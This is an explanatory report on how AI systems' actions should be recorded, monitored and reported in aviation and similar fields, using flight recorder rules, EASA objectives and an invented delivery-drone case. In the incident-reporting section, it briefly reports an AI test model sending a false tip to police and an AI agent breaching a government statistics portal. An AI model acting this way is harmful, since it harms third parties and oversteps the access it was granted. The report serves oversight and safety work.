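On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug separated from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 as the Boeing 737 climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The crew returned safely, but nobody pulled the circuit breaker to stop the cockpit voice recorder, which held only two hours of audio and overwrote its recording of the incident. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," said Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

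NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) calls for 25-hour recorders on new and existing aircraft and better procedures for preserving audio. The investigation also found that Boeing staff had opened the door plug in the factory without creating the removal record that the company's procedures required. Nobody inspected the plug after it was closed, and the four bolts that should have secured it were missing when the aircraft left the factory. A 25-hour recorder would have saved the cockpit audio, but it would not have supplied the missing factory record.

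An earlier case led the NTSB to recommend 25-hour recorders. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made decisions, worked together or perceived the scene.

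According to the FAA, a 2018 NTSB report listed 14 events since 2003 in which recorders had been overwritten. In January 2024, the NTSB counted at least 14 more investigations that overwriting had hampered since that report.

### The 25-hour rule

The FAA's rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and raises the minimum recording time from 2 hours to 25. It applies only to newly built aircraft, in three stages:

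- **Built from 16 May 2025:** airliners, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats.
- **Built from 2 February 2027:** aircraft of at least 27,000 kg with 29 or fewer seats.
- **Built from 2 February 2029:** lighter aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder.

The first date comes from a law that Congress passed in 2024, which also requires operators to retrofit existing airliners by May 2030. By then, ICAO and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already required 25-hour recorders on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, although ICAO's standard covers only commercial transport.

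A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour model, and the FAA puts the total cost of the rule at up to $69.7 million over 20 years. The agency could not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent, but calculated that preventing five deaths in that time would cover the cost. This seems modest, though the estimate excludes retrofits. Replacing the recorders on all of the roughly 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $580 million for equipment alone.

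Even a 25-hour recorder will sometimes overwrite the audio investigators need. The NTSB learned of the San Francisco incident 46 hours after it happened, and of a 2013 loss of pitch control at Austin, Texas, after four days. An aircraft that has power for 12 hours a day records 23 hours of audio in 46 hours, and 48 hours in four days. At that rate, a 25-hour recorder would barely have kept the San Francisco approach and would have lost the Austin takeoff, so someone still has to stop the recorder or copy its data promptly.

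Pilots and their unions told the FAA that with longer recordings, employers might misread private conversations, and that crews might speak less freely as a result, which could reduce safety. The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's licence, but acknowledged that it has no control over what an operator does with a recording it owns.

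A recorder for an AI system could combine a long loop with the automatic lock from the car's device. The drone D-17 could lock its memory after any forced landing, without relying on a controller to remember. The recorder would still need the long loop for events like the one at San Francisco, where there is no collision and nobody recognises the danger until later.

### EASA's recording objective for AI

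EASA has started to specify what a recorder should store when an aircraft's equipment includes a machine-learning system. The second issue of its AI concept paper sets out objectives for companies seeking approval for such systems. Under Objective EXP-09, they should provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with users.

The paper distinguishes three uses of the data. The organisation using the system monitors its safety as part of its SMS, the company that obtained the approval watches for problems such as drift in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. EASA lists five "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept for meeting the objective. Under the first, EXP-09-1, which applies to all three uses, recording should start automatically before or when the AI system begins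 operating and continue for as long as it operates. The other four treat the first two uses together and investigation separately.

| | Routine monitoring (EXP-09-2 and 09-3) | Investigation (EXP-09-4 and 09-5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the data should show | Each deviation from expected behaviour, with its time and severity; trends over longer periods | The sequence of inputs and outputs; breakdowns in communication with the user; unexpected behaviour |
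| Storage | No need for crash protection | Crashworthy memory if the system is airborne; data must last for long periods without power |
| Retrieval | Timely and complete access; automatic processing of some data | Ways to find the memory and read it even if damaged |

Separating monitoring from investigation makes sense because monitoring needs data from many flights, while an investigation needs a detailed account of one. Many airlines already do routine flight data monitoring, which does not require a crash-protected recorder. EASA allows a single device to serve both purposes.

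A related objective, EXP-08, calls for recording whether the inputs were within the range the system was designed for, whether the outputs were within their limits, and whether the system's confidence was high enough. These results go into the monitoring data, which need not survive a crash. That could be a problem, because investigators would surely want to know whether a landing system had low confidence just before an accident. The investigation requirements are broad enough to cover these results but do not mention them explicitly.

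Both sets of requirements include the tools and documents for converting the data into a readable form. Conventional flight recorders also need these, because they store raw numbers that mean little without a description of what each one represents. In a reply published by Ireland's air accident investigation unit (AAIU, 2026), EASA describes the conversion problem as already well known. A manufacturer that changes the format of its AI data with every software update could make the problem worse.

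EASA also notes that sending the AI system's data to a dedicated recorder is often preferable. This protects the data if the system fails, but it does not create an independent record. The aircraft's sensors provide a better check. If the AI system's data shows a command to turn left but the flight data recorder shows the controls moving right, investigators know that something went wrong between the command and the controls.

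### From concept paper to regulation

EXP-09 is not yet binding. EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them.

EASA began the formal process on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes the logging requirement in Article 12, so the proposal's scope covers recording. Article 12 does not mention crash protection, so a requirement for crashworthy memory would have to come from aviation law. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association,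 which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for aviation if nobody can track their inputs and decisions.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement (EASA, 2026) mentions no change to recording. EASA (2026) still called the third issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference. That conference paper encourages aviation authorities to ask how operators will detect drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service, but sets no recorder requirements.

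Recording will matter more for these systems than for the ones in the second issue. After an incident involving an AI assistant, a pilot can describe what the assistant displayed and how the crew responded. If nobody was on board or watching, investigators have only the records to work from.

### What the recorders miss

A conventional flight data recorder could easily store what a neural network detects in camera images, but it has far too little capacity for the images themselves. One common recorder format carries 1,024 values of 12 bits each per second, or about 138 megabytes in 25 hours. A single uncompressed high-definition colour camera, at 30 frames per second, produces about 187 megabytes every second, or nearly 17 terabytes in 25 hours.

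Compressing the video would save most of that space, but it usually changes the pixels slightly. If engineers later run the network on the compressed images, its outputs may differ from those it produced in flight. A reasonable compromise is to keep the outputs, confidence values and software version for the whole flight, and exact images only for a short period around each unusual event. However, this relies on something triggering the recorder to save the images. If the network fails to detect a person, it may raise no alarm, and the recorder might not keep the images that investigators need.

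When a remote server makes the decision, the vehicle's recorder holds only part of the evidence. A recorder on D-17 could show that a command to follow route R-8 arrived and how much charge the battery had at the time. It could not show that the dispatcher, which runs on the ground, had used a battery reading 24 minutes old. Nor could it distinguish a command the server never sent from one the network lost. EXP-09-5 specifies crashworthy memory only for airborne systems, which is sensible because a forced landing does not damage the server. The risk to the server's records is that someone deletes them or that they expire before investigators request them.

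Remote operators create a similar gap. Regulation 157 assumes a driver in the vehicle, and its list of events includes the driver being out of the seat or unfastening the seat belt. If someone was controlling the vehicle from an office, investigators would want to know what was on the screen and when it appeared. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second is 5 metres further on than the video shows. EXP-09-4 partly covers this by suggesting that investigators may need voice communications or images of the user's workstation.

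### Crash protection and tamper evidence

A recorder can survive a fire without being tamper-evident. None of EXP-09, its means of compliance or Part 563 requires hashes, signatures or outside checkpoints. The FAA's 25-hour rule changes the recording time but not the recorder's technical specifications. Regulation 157 requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as an anti-tampering design, but lets the manufacturer choose the method. California's read-only format makes changes harder, though it gives an outsider no way to check for them.

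Aviation has managed without cryptography largely because investigators take custody of the sealed recorder after a major accident. A baggage tractor or delivery drone is more likely to go straight back to its operator's workshop, where staff could copy, replace or erase the memory before anyone else examines it. The case for tamper evidence is therefore stronger for these vehicles than for airliners.

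Hash chains need some adaptation for a device that overwrites its data. Once the recorder replaces the first block of data, the oldest surviving block contains the hash of a block that no longer exists. An investigator can check everything from that block on, but must use sequence numbers and the device's known storage capacity to distinguish normal overwriting from deliberate deletion. Sending a checkpoint over the device's radio link every minute would expose a replaced or rewritten memory. A checkpoint cannot restore overwritten data, so the device would still need enough memory and a reliable way to lock it.

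## How safety management systems use the records

A safety management system (SMS) needs records from routine operations as well as from accidents, so that staff can spot hazards early. Airlines have used routine flight records this way for decades, and much of their method would work for the records of an AI system.

The main US rule is 14 CFR Part 5, available with its later amendments in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015). It requires a company to collect data on its operations, compare its safety performance with its objectives and correct any shortfall. In 2024 the FAA extended the rule to charter operators, air tours and many aircraft manufacturers. Existing charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The same deadline would apply to a drone-delivery company that already held the same kind of certificate.

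### Flight data monitoring

Flight data monitoring is the routine use of recordings from normal flights to improve safety. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), an operator records every flight, collects the data, runs software to find deviations, and uses the results to identify hazards and check its safety measures. EU rules require flight data monitoring for commercial aeroplanes over 27,000 kg and for many offshore helicopters.

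The software produces events and measurements. An event is a deviation beyond a set threshold, such as a high rate of descent below 500 feet. A measurement is a value that the software takes from every flight, such as the maximum torque during take-off. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), which covers offshore helicopters, notes that measurements can reveal a trend before any flight crosses a threshold. Staff validate each event, deciding whether it was genuine and abnormal, before they look for causes.

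For the drone dispatcher, an event might be any reroute based on a battery reading more than five minutes old, and the matching measurement would be the age of the reading at every reroute. Drone D-17 made a forced landing after the dispatcher relied on a reading 24 minutes old. If the typical age had been rising for weeks, a simple chart would have shown it before D-17 took off.

### One hazard through the cycle

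The table follows the battery problem through the SMS. The middle column contains operational data, and the right column contains the safety records the company produces from it. The details are invented.

| Step | Operational data | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a deviation | D-17's action record, with the time of the battery reading | A validated event: the reading was 24 minutes old |
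| Identify the hazard | The age of the reading at every reroute that quarter | A hazard entry: the dispatcher makes forecasts from outdated readings |
| Assess the risk | How often readings were old, and which routes crossed busy places | An assessment of severity and likelihood, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Add a control | Trial results for a proposed age limit | An approved control: the gateway refuses reroutes based on readings over two minutes old |
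| Check the control | Refused commands, and battery levels at landing | A finding that the control is effective or ineffective |

Assessing the risk requires judgement. Monitoring software might label every reading over 20 minutes old "high severity", but EASA warns against treating such labels as levels of safety risk. An old reading hardly matters on a two-minute flight with a full battery. Before the company introduces a control, Part 5 requires it to judge whether the control would make the risk acceptable. The company must also report the hazard to any other organisation that contributes to the safety of its service and could help to address it, which here would include the dispatcher's supplier.

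EASA recommends checking that a control has reduced the risk and has not moved it elsewhere. The two-minute limit could easily move it, because a drone may continue on its original route into a storm if the gateway refuses a reroute. The company would therefore need to track what happened to each drone after a refusal, which a log of executed commands alone would not show.

### Keeping proof of the safety work

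The action log records what the dispatcher did, but not whether anyone in the company responded. FAA's *Aviation Organizations Performance of SMS* lists what inspectors may ask to see instead, including risk decisions, findings on whether controls work, and evidence that the accountable executive reviewed them. Supporting evidence can include trend charts, signed risk acceptances and minutes of safety meetings. ICAO makes a related distinction between safety data, which are collected facts, and safety information, which is data processed to make it useful.

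Part 5 requires a company to keep the results of its risk management for as long as the risk control remains relevant, and the results of its safety assurance for at least five years. Part 5 sets no retention period for the operational data behind these results. EASA expects operators to keep all flight data at least until they have analysed the significant events.

A company could therefore delete the log that supported a finding that its two-minute limit works, but keep the finding for years. Each finding should at least include the period it covers, the number of records, the version of the analysis software and the hash of the log. The hash can show whether a surviving copy of the log matches the one the company analysed.

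### An override rate with missing actions

A safety performance indicator is a metric that an organisation uses to measure and monitor its safety performance. ICAO's revised definition, which applies from 26 November 2026, adds that this includes progress towards a safety objective. An indicator often has a trigger, a level at which the organisation must act.

One indicator for an AI system is how often people override it. Suppose the dispatcher's log for a quarter contains 40,000 route changes, of which controllers overrode 12. The override rate is 0.3 per 1,000. The company then compares this log with the gateway's independent record and finds 400 route changes that the dispatcher never logged. The gateway records commands but not overrides, so the company doesn't know how many of these changes controllers overrode.

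| Assumption about the 400 unlogged actions | Total overrides | Rate per 1,000 of 40,400 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers overrode none | 12 | 0.3 |
| Controllers overrode 10% | 52 | 1.3 |
| Controllers overrode all | 412 | 10.2 |

Although the log is 99% complete, the true rate could be 34 times the reported rate. The last row is an extreme case, but the second row is quite plausible. If the logger tends to fail when a controller interrupts the dispatcher, most of the missing actions will be overrides.

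Aviation accepts much larger gaps. Under the minimums that EASA adopted in December 2025, which apply two years later, operators need usable data from 80% of flights, or 60% if they have fewer than 20 aircraft in the programme. This is reasonable if the gaps come from broken recorders or forgotten downloads, since neither has much to do with how the flight went. But an agent's log may be missing the most unusual actions, so the percentage of actions logged is not enough to judge whether the log is adequate. The company should report the override rate together with the number of unlogged actions, and set a trigger for each.

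Even a complete log would leave some uncertainty about the underlying rate, because 12 overrides is a small count. If overrides occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.16 to 0.52 per 1,000. A rise from 12 overrides to 15 the next quarter would probably be due to chance.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. The dispatcher may be choosing sound routes, or the controllers may have stopped checking them. To tell these apart, the company could include deliberately bad routes in simulator sessions and count how many the controllers reject.

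### The rule of three

If the log had shown no overrides, the true rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit. If each of *n* independent actions has the same probability *p* of an override, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no overrides in 40,000 actions, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 ÷ 40,000, or 0.075 per 1,000 actions.

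By the same rule, showing that an event happens less than once in a million actions takes three million actions without that event. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% for 10 actions when the exact answer is 26%.

The rule fails when its assumptions do:

- **Unlogged actions.** With 400 actions missing, the worst case is 400 overrides in 40,400 actions, or 9.9 per 1,000. The rule's limit of 0.075 covers only the logged actions.
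- **Actions that are not independent.** If all 40,000 reroutes took place on 60 windy days, and reroutes on the same day tended to succeed or fail together, the effective sample could be closer to 60 than to 40,000. The limit would then be about 5% of days.
- **Changed conditions.** Summer flights say little about ice, and a new model version needs its own count.
- **Events that nobody could detect.** A log with no recorded near misses is weak evidence if the drones have no means of sensing one.

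The rule can also help with the 400 unlogged actions in the first example. Suppose the company spends an afternoon checking 100 of them, picked at random, against the controllers' console and the drones' own data, and finds no overrides. The rule gives a limit of 3%, or about 12 of the 400. Adding the 12 known overrides makes 24 in 40,400 actions, so the plausible maximum falls from 10.2 to about 0.6 per 1,000.

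### Deviations without a threshold

Thresholds detect only the problems that somebody expected. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that this is a particular weakness with software, because software keeps doing what its programmers specified even in conditions they never considered, whereas a worn pump eventually breaks. Every component can appear to meet its specification while the whole system becomes less safe.

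The report also recommends monitoring the assumptions engineers relied on during design. For the dispatcher, one assumption might be that battery readings arrive every minute. A broken assumption is worth recording even if the flight ends normally.

Unusual sequences of actions can reveal problems too. In 2008, NASA researchers demonstrated an algorithm called sequenceMiner, which learned the normal order of pilots' button presses from thousands of flights. It flagged a flight on which a pilot had pressed the autopilot switch many times at 16 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute before landing. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about which mode the autopilot was in. The same approach might find an agent that repeatedly requests and cancels the same route, even if each request is within the rules.

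The National Academies note that a flight recorder may store the autopilot's mode but not the button press that selected it, so analysts cannot tell whether the pilot or the software changed the mode. An action record that lists the model's proposal, the person's approval and the command separately would avoid this ambiguity.

### A new model version as a managed change

Part 5 requires risk management for new systems and for revisions of existing ones. A new version of the dispatcher's model seems to count as a revision, even if the screens and commands look the same. ICAO defines change management as a formal process that accounts for the effects of a change on known hazards and defences before the change happens. An operator will find this difficult if the supplier updates a rented model without notice. The operator should negotiate advance notice and treat any unexpected version number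 in the action records as an event.

The US process safety rule for plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119) requires a written procedure for managing changes, but exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn valve with an identical one without a formal review. This works because a valve's specification covers nearly everything that matters about it. But a new AI model can accept the same inputs as the old one, produce the same kinds of output and pass the same acceptance tests, yet choose riskier routes in a crosswind. Part 5 has no such exemption, which seems better for AI, though a minor update may need only a brief review.

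Old action records help engineers test the new version. If the operator kept the original inputs as well as their hashes, engineers can give the new model last quarter's wind warnings and battery readings and compare its routes with the old ones. The comparison is reliable only until the two models make different decisions. If the new model sends D-17 along a different route, the later battery readings no longer apply, because they were recorded on the old route.

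Operators could next run both versions of the model on live data while only the old one controls the drones. EASA similarly suggests that operators changing monitoring software keep the old program running for several months to validate the new one's output. Operators should then introduce the new model gradually, with a tested way to return to the old one.

The company should treat early figures from the new version with caution. At the old rate of 0.3 overrides per 1,000 actions, it would expect three in the first 10,000. If overrides are independent, chance alone would produce six or more, at least double the expected number, about 8% of the time. With 40,000 actions a quarter, the company would expect 12 overrides, and chance would produce 24 or more only about once in 700 quarters. A small operator may have to wait months to tell whether the rate has changed, so it should also track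 more frequent signs of trouble, such as old battery readings.

### Just culture and confidential data

Just culture is the principle that an organisation does not punish staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but still acts against gross negligence and deliberate violations. Part 5 requires companies to have both a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal and a policy that defines unacceptable behaviour and when discipline applies.

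Monitoring data need similar protection. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* requires the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of its data. EASA describes an arrangement in which only a gatekeeper, typically a representative of the pilots' association, may link an event to the crew's identity. If analysts want to know why an approach was unstable, the gatekeeper or another designated person can speak to the pilots in confidence.

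Data rarely explain what people were thinking. D-17's record shows that the duty controller, Okafor, approved the route from a prompt that did not mention the age of the battery reading. Only Okafor can say whether controllers had been asking for the reading's age for months, or whether they were too busy that afternoon to read prompts. A controller who expects punishment is unlikely to volunteer that information.

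Tamper-evident logs make confidentiality harder because, if Okafor's name is part of a hashed record, the company cannot remove it later without breaking the hash chain. A better design puts a code in the record and leaves the list of names with the gatekeeper. In a small team, though, anyone with the rota can still work out who was on duty at 16:05. Whether a court or an investigator can obtain the names is a separate legal question.

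### Surveillance and overload

Staff might still object that recording every AI action also records every human reaction to it. The log would show how long each controller took to approve a route, how often each one disagreed with the dispatcher and who was slowest at the end of a night shift, which is closer monitoring than any supervisor could manage. Controllers who know that managers count their overrides may also change how often they override, which would make the count a less reliable indicator and harm the working atmosphere.

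Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), the discussion paper from a mid-2026 safety forum in Brussels, acknowledges that staff may see AI-supported safety monitoring as surveillance. It recommends setting limits on its use before deployment, explaining them to staff and preventing the use of safety outputs for inappropriate discipline. For flight data, EASA goes further and recommends a formal agreement between management and crew.

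These answers are good as long as the company keeps its promises. Companies can be tempted to use the data for other purposes, because the data can reveal a lot about individuals. Members of the National Academies committee knew of cases in which analysts had traced deviations back to specific flight instructors. The safest course is to collect only what the safety case needs. A company monitoring old battery readings, for example, does not need controllers' response times.

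The other objection is that nobody could read so many records. Reviewing 40,000 actions at one minute each would take an analyst 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Automatic filters reduce the reading, but most of their alerts can be false. Suppose 12 of the actions were unsafe, and a filter flags 90% of unsafe actions and 1% of safe ones. It would produce about 411 alerts, and only about 11 would be for unsafe actions. An analyst who finds a problem in fewer than 3% of alerts may soon stop looking carefully.

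Flight data monitoring programs prioritize the most serious deviations. EASA expects operators to validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 days of detection, and does not expect the same speed for the rest. Flight Safety Foundation reports some optimism that AI will let analysts study everyday operations as well as failures, along with a warning that a badly trained filter could discard relevant deviations. If the filter uses the same model as the dispatcher, it may also miss the same mistakes. Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged actions each month would show roughly how much the filter misses.

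The forum was mostly about AI tools that help people do safety work, such as sorting incident reports, and much less about recording what an AI system does. Its advice on managing models still applies to both, and includes version control, monitoring for declining performance, fresh validation after significant changes and criteria for retiring a model. The paper also warns that AI outputs may be hard to defend in an audit if nobody can trace the data behind them, but the safeguards listed beside this warning repeat the cybersecurity entry word for word, apparently by mistake.

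### From weeks to minutes

Flight data monitoring is slow by design. EASA's minimum is to process 80% of collected flights within 22 days, or before the same aircraft has made 10 more flights. This is fast enough to find a trend in landings, but too slow to intervene in a case like D-17, which came down 11 minutes after its reroute.

NASA has been working on a faster approach called in-time aviation safety management. It is a continuous loop of monitoring, assessing and mitigating hazards, which should run quickly enough to deal with a hazard before it causes harm. The time available might be seconds for a drone losing power and months for a slowly developing maintenance problem. An in-time monitor could have detected the old battery reading at 16:05, requested a new one and alerted the controller while D-17 still had enough charge to turn back.

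Faster monitoring is less reliable. A monitor that acts within seconds has to use records that nobody has yet compared with an independent source, and an entry that the logger dropped cannot trigger an alarm. The in-time monitor should therefore take data directly from the drone where possible, and the slower checks should continue afterwards. Flight Safety Foundation notes that faster analysis also puts pressure on managers to act sooner. A safety board that meets once a quarter gains little from alerts that arrive within seconds, so decisions need to be faster too.

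### Evidence of safer operations

There is little direct evidence that AI audit trails have made operations safer. Flight Safety Foundation's paper reports no measured effect. Experiments by Bindschaedler and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues showed how well records can expose tampering and gaps, but not whether operators that keep them have fewer accidents.

The case therefore rests mainly on the analogy with flight data monitoring, whose benefits are also slow to appear. EASA estimates that an inexperienced operator may need a year to get a programme working and another year to see any safety or cost benefits. When EASA tightened its guidance in 2025, it expected safety to improve but planned no specific evaluation of the changes.

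Organisations can also end up collecting data for its own sake. Members of the National Academies committee had seen organisations strictly follow the FAA's SMS criteria, including those on data collection and analysis, with no visible sign that the system led to any changes. The committee suggests tracking how many reports staff submit and how many changes follow, since a very low or very high number of either can indicate a problem.

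A drone company with several depots could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. It could introduce the new records at a few randomly chosen depots first, then compare those depots with the rest on how quickly they find hazards and how often the same problems return. Accidents would probably be too rare to compare, but forced landings might not be. The company would have to count forced landings the same way at every depot, preferably from the drones' own data. Otherwise, depots with better logging could look more dangerous.

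## How the records feed mandatory incident reports

At 16:16 on Wednesday 14 October 2026, drone D-17 came down in a supermarket car park, eleven minutes after the dispatcher changed its route. Nobody was injured. The company must decide whether the law requires a report and, if so, who should receive it and by when. It can use its action records to answer many of the questions on a typical report form. The records are less useful for deciding whether to report, because most legal thresholds depend on harm and the records don't cover injuries.

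### Comparing the event with the threshold

Staff first compare the event with the law's list of reportable events, a step usually called triage. In EU civil aviation, that law is Regulation 376/2014, which covers occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Drones that need no certificate or declaration mostly fall outside it, unless someone died or was seriously injured, or the event involved a crewed aircraft. A company that delivers over towns would normally need an authorisation, so the regulation probably covers D-17.

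Staff have to judge whether the landing posed a significant risk. The policy evaluation field shows that the new route passed over people. D-17's own data shows how much charge the drone had left and whether it could still steer away from shoppers. If staff remain unsure, they can report voluntarily under the same regulation.

Article 73 of the AI Act instead bases reporting on outcomes. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidelines from September 2025 include indirect harm, for example when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on the result chooses the wrong treatment. D-17's landing had none of these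 outcomes, and aviation products fall mostly outside the Act anyway.

Two American reporting rules have different triggers. The road safety agency, NHTSA, requires reports of certain crashes if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of fault. A car maker therefore needs a dependable record of when the system switched on and off. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction that injured nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If that rule applied to drones, the company would have to judge whether another forecast based on an old battery reading would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

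### When the clock starts

Most deadlines run from when the company became aware of the event, which can be long after it happened. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model under test at the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and contacted the police in early October. If the deadline runs from detection, the weeks before it do not count against the company, which gives companies little reason to improve their monitoring.

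Some regimes limit this by defining awareness broadly. The FDA's rule generally treats a manufacturer as aware once any of its employees is aware. NHTSA's order counts information from any source, including a news story.

For D-17, the controller saw the landing report at 16:16. Under Regulation 376/2014, individuals have 72 hours to report to their organisation, and the organisation has 72 hours after it becomes aware to report to the authority. Adding the two periods together would be unwise, because if an automatic alert reached the safety office at 16:17, an authority would probably count the organisation's 72 hours from then, and the deadline would fall on Saturday afternoon.

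The action log does not show when anyone noticed a problem, so the company needs a separate incident log that records the time of the first alert, who first read it and when, and the time of each triage decision. A company has a motive to move these times later, so the incident log needs a hash chain and outside checkpoints as much as the action log does.

Good records can also make a report due sooner. Article 73 requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days usually quoted are the outer limit. A provider that finds the link in its records on the second day should report then.

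### Preserving the records

Staff should start preserving data before triage is complete, because some of it will not last that long. For D-17, they should lock the drone's memory, suspend automatic deletion at the dispatch gateway, and copy the battery readings and the original wind warning. They should also ask the model's supplier to keep its copies of the dispatcher's exchanges.

Engineers will want to fix the dispatcher at once, but doing so can destroy evidence. Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. The company can still take a dangerous dispatcher out of service, save the exact version that was running, and repair a copy.

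### First notice, follow-up and closure

A first notice rarely explains the cause, and Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

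D-17's first notice could give the time and place of the landing, the command that preceded it, the software version and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. It should also list what the company does not yet know. Including the hash of the preserved log would give the authority a checkpoint within 72 hours without disclosing personal data.

Follow-up reports replace the guesses in the first report with findings. Under Regulation 376/2014, an organisation that identifies a safety risk must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original notification and, in principle, its final results within three months. If the controller notified the company on the day of the landing, the deadlines would be 13 November and 14 January. The company should keep every version it sends so readers can see when the explanation changed and which records prompted the change.

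A company should close a hazard only once it has shown that the fix worked. For the drone company, this means showing that the gateway now rejects old battery readings and that rejecting them has not caused other problems. The hazard should stay open in the company's SMS until then, even if an authority closes its file earlier.

### Which fields answer which questions

The frontier-AI laws require very little in an incident report. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the statutory text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to include logs.

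*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what a useful report must explain, including how the company detected the event, how long each stage took and whether there had been earlier warnings. The table below matches questions like these to the action record.

| Question on a report | Fields that help | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Time, clock error and sequence number in the header | Nothing, if the clocks agree |
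| What did the system do? | Intent, execution and effects | Data from the vehicle or the affected party |
| Did anyone instruct or authorise it? | Human approval, policy evaluation and delegation provenance | The approval server's own log |
| Did outside content influence it? | Context provenance | The original documents, not only their hashes |
| Was it a test or live use? | Context provenance | The test plan, including what it was meant to provoke |
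| Which model and safeguards were running? | Code provenance and policy evaluation | The supplier's model name and version |
| Had it happened before? | The same fields in earlier records | Earlier reports and complaints |
| When did the company find out? | None | The incident log |
| How serious was the harm? | None | Medical, engineering or financial evidence |

The last two rows usually determine whether the event is reportable and when the report is due. An operator with excellent action records could still miss a deadline because nobody wrote down when the first complaint arrived.

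### Seven regimes compared

The deadlines range from one day to a month. The Article 55 row covers the AI Act's separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the NHTSA row follows the agency's order as amended in June 2025. Most of these rules are new or recently amended, so a company should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Logs required with the report? |
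|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | No, but authorities can request them |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident linked to one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No |
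| EU Regulation 376/2014 (aviation) | A listed occurrence that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours, then analysis at 30 days and 3 months | National aviation authority, or EASA for organisations it oversees | No, but certain data fields are mandatory |
| NHTSA's standing order (US) | A crash with automated driving on, and for example a death or an airbag deployment | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | NHTSA | No |
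| FDA, 21 CFR Part 803 (US medical devices) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | No |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | No |

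None of the seven requires an action log with the first report. An authority normally receives the company's summary of its records and has to ask for the records themselves.

Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and a 2026 regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for those systems. The timing is uncertain because the regulation changed the dates of a different chapter from the one containing Article 73. For medical devices and some products with equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, so if a faulty AI scanner injured a patient, the injury would be reported through the medical-device system.

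One event can trigger several reporting duties. If a driverless car injured a passenger and exposed other customers' medical details, its operator might face vehicle, privacy and contractual reporting deadlines, each counted from a different moment. One incident log with precise times is easier to defend than three separate accounts.

### How the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

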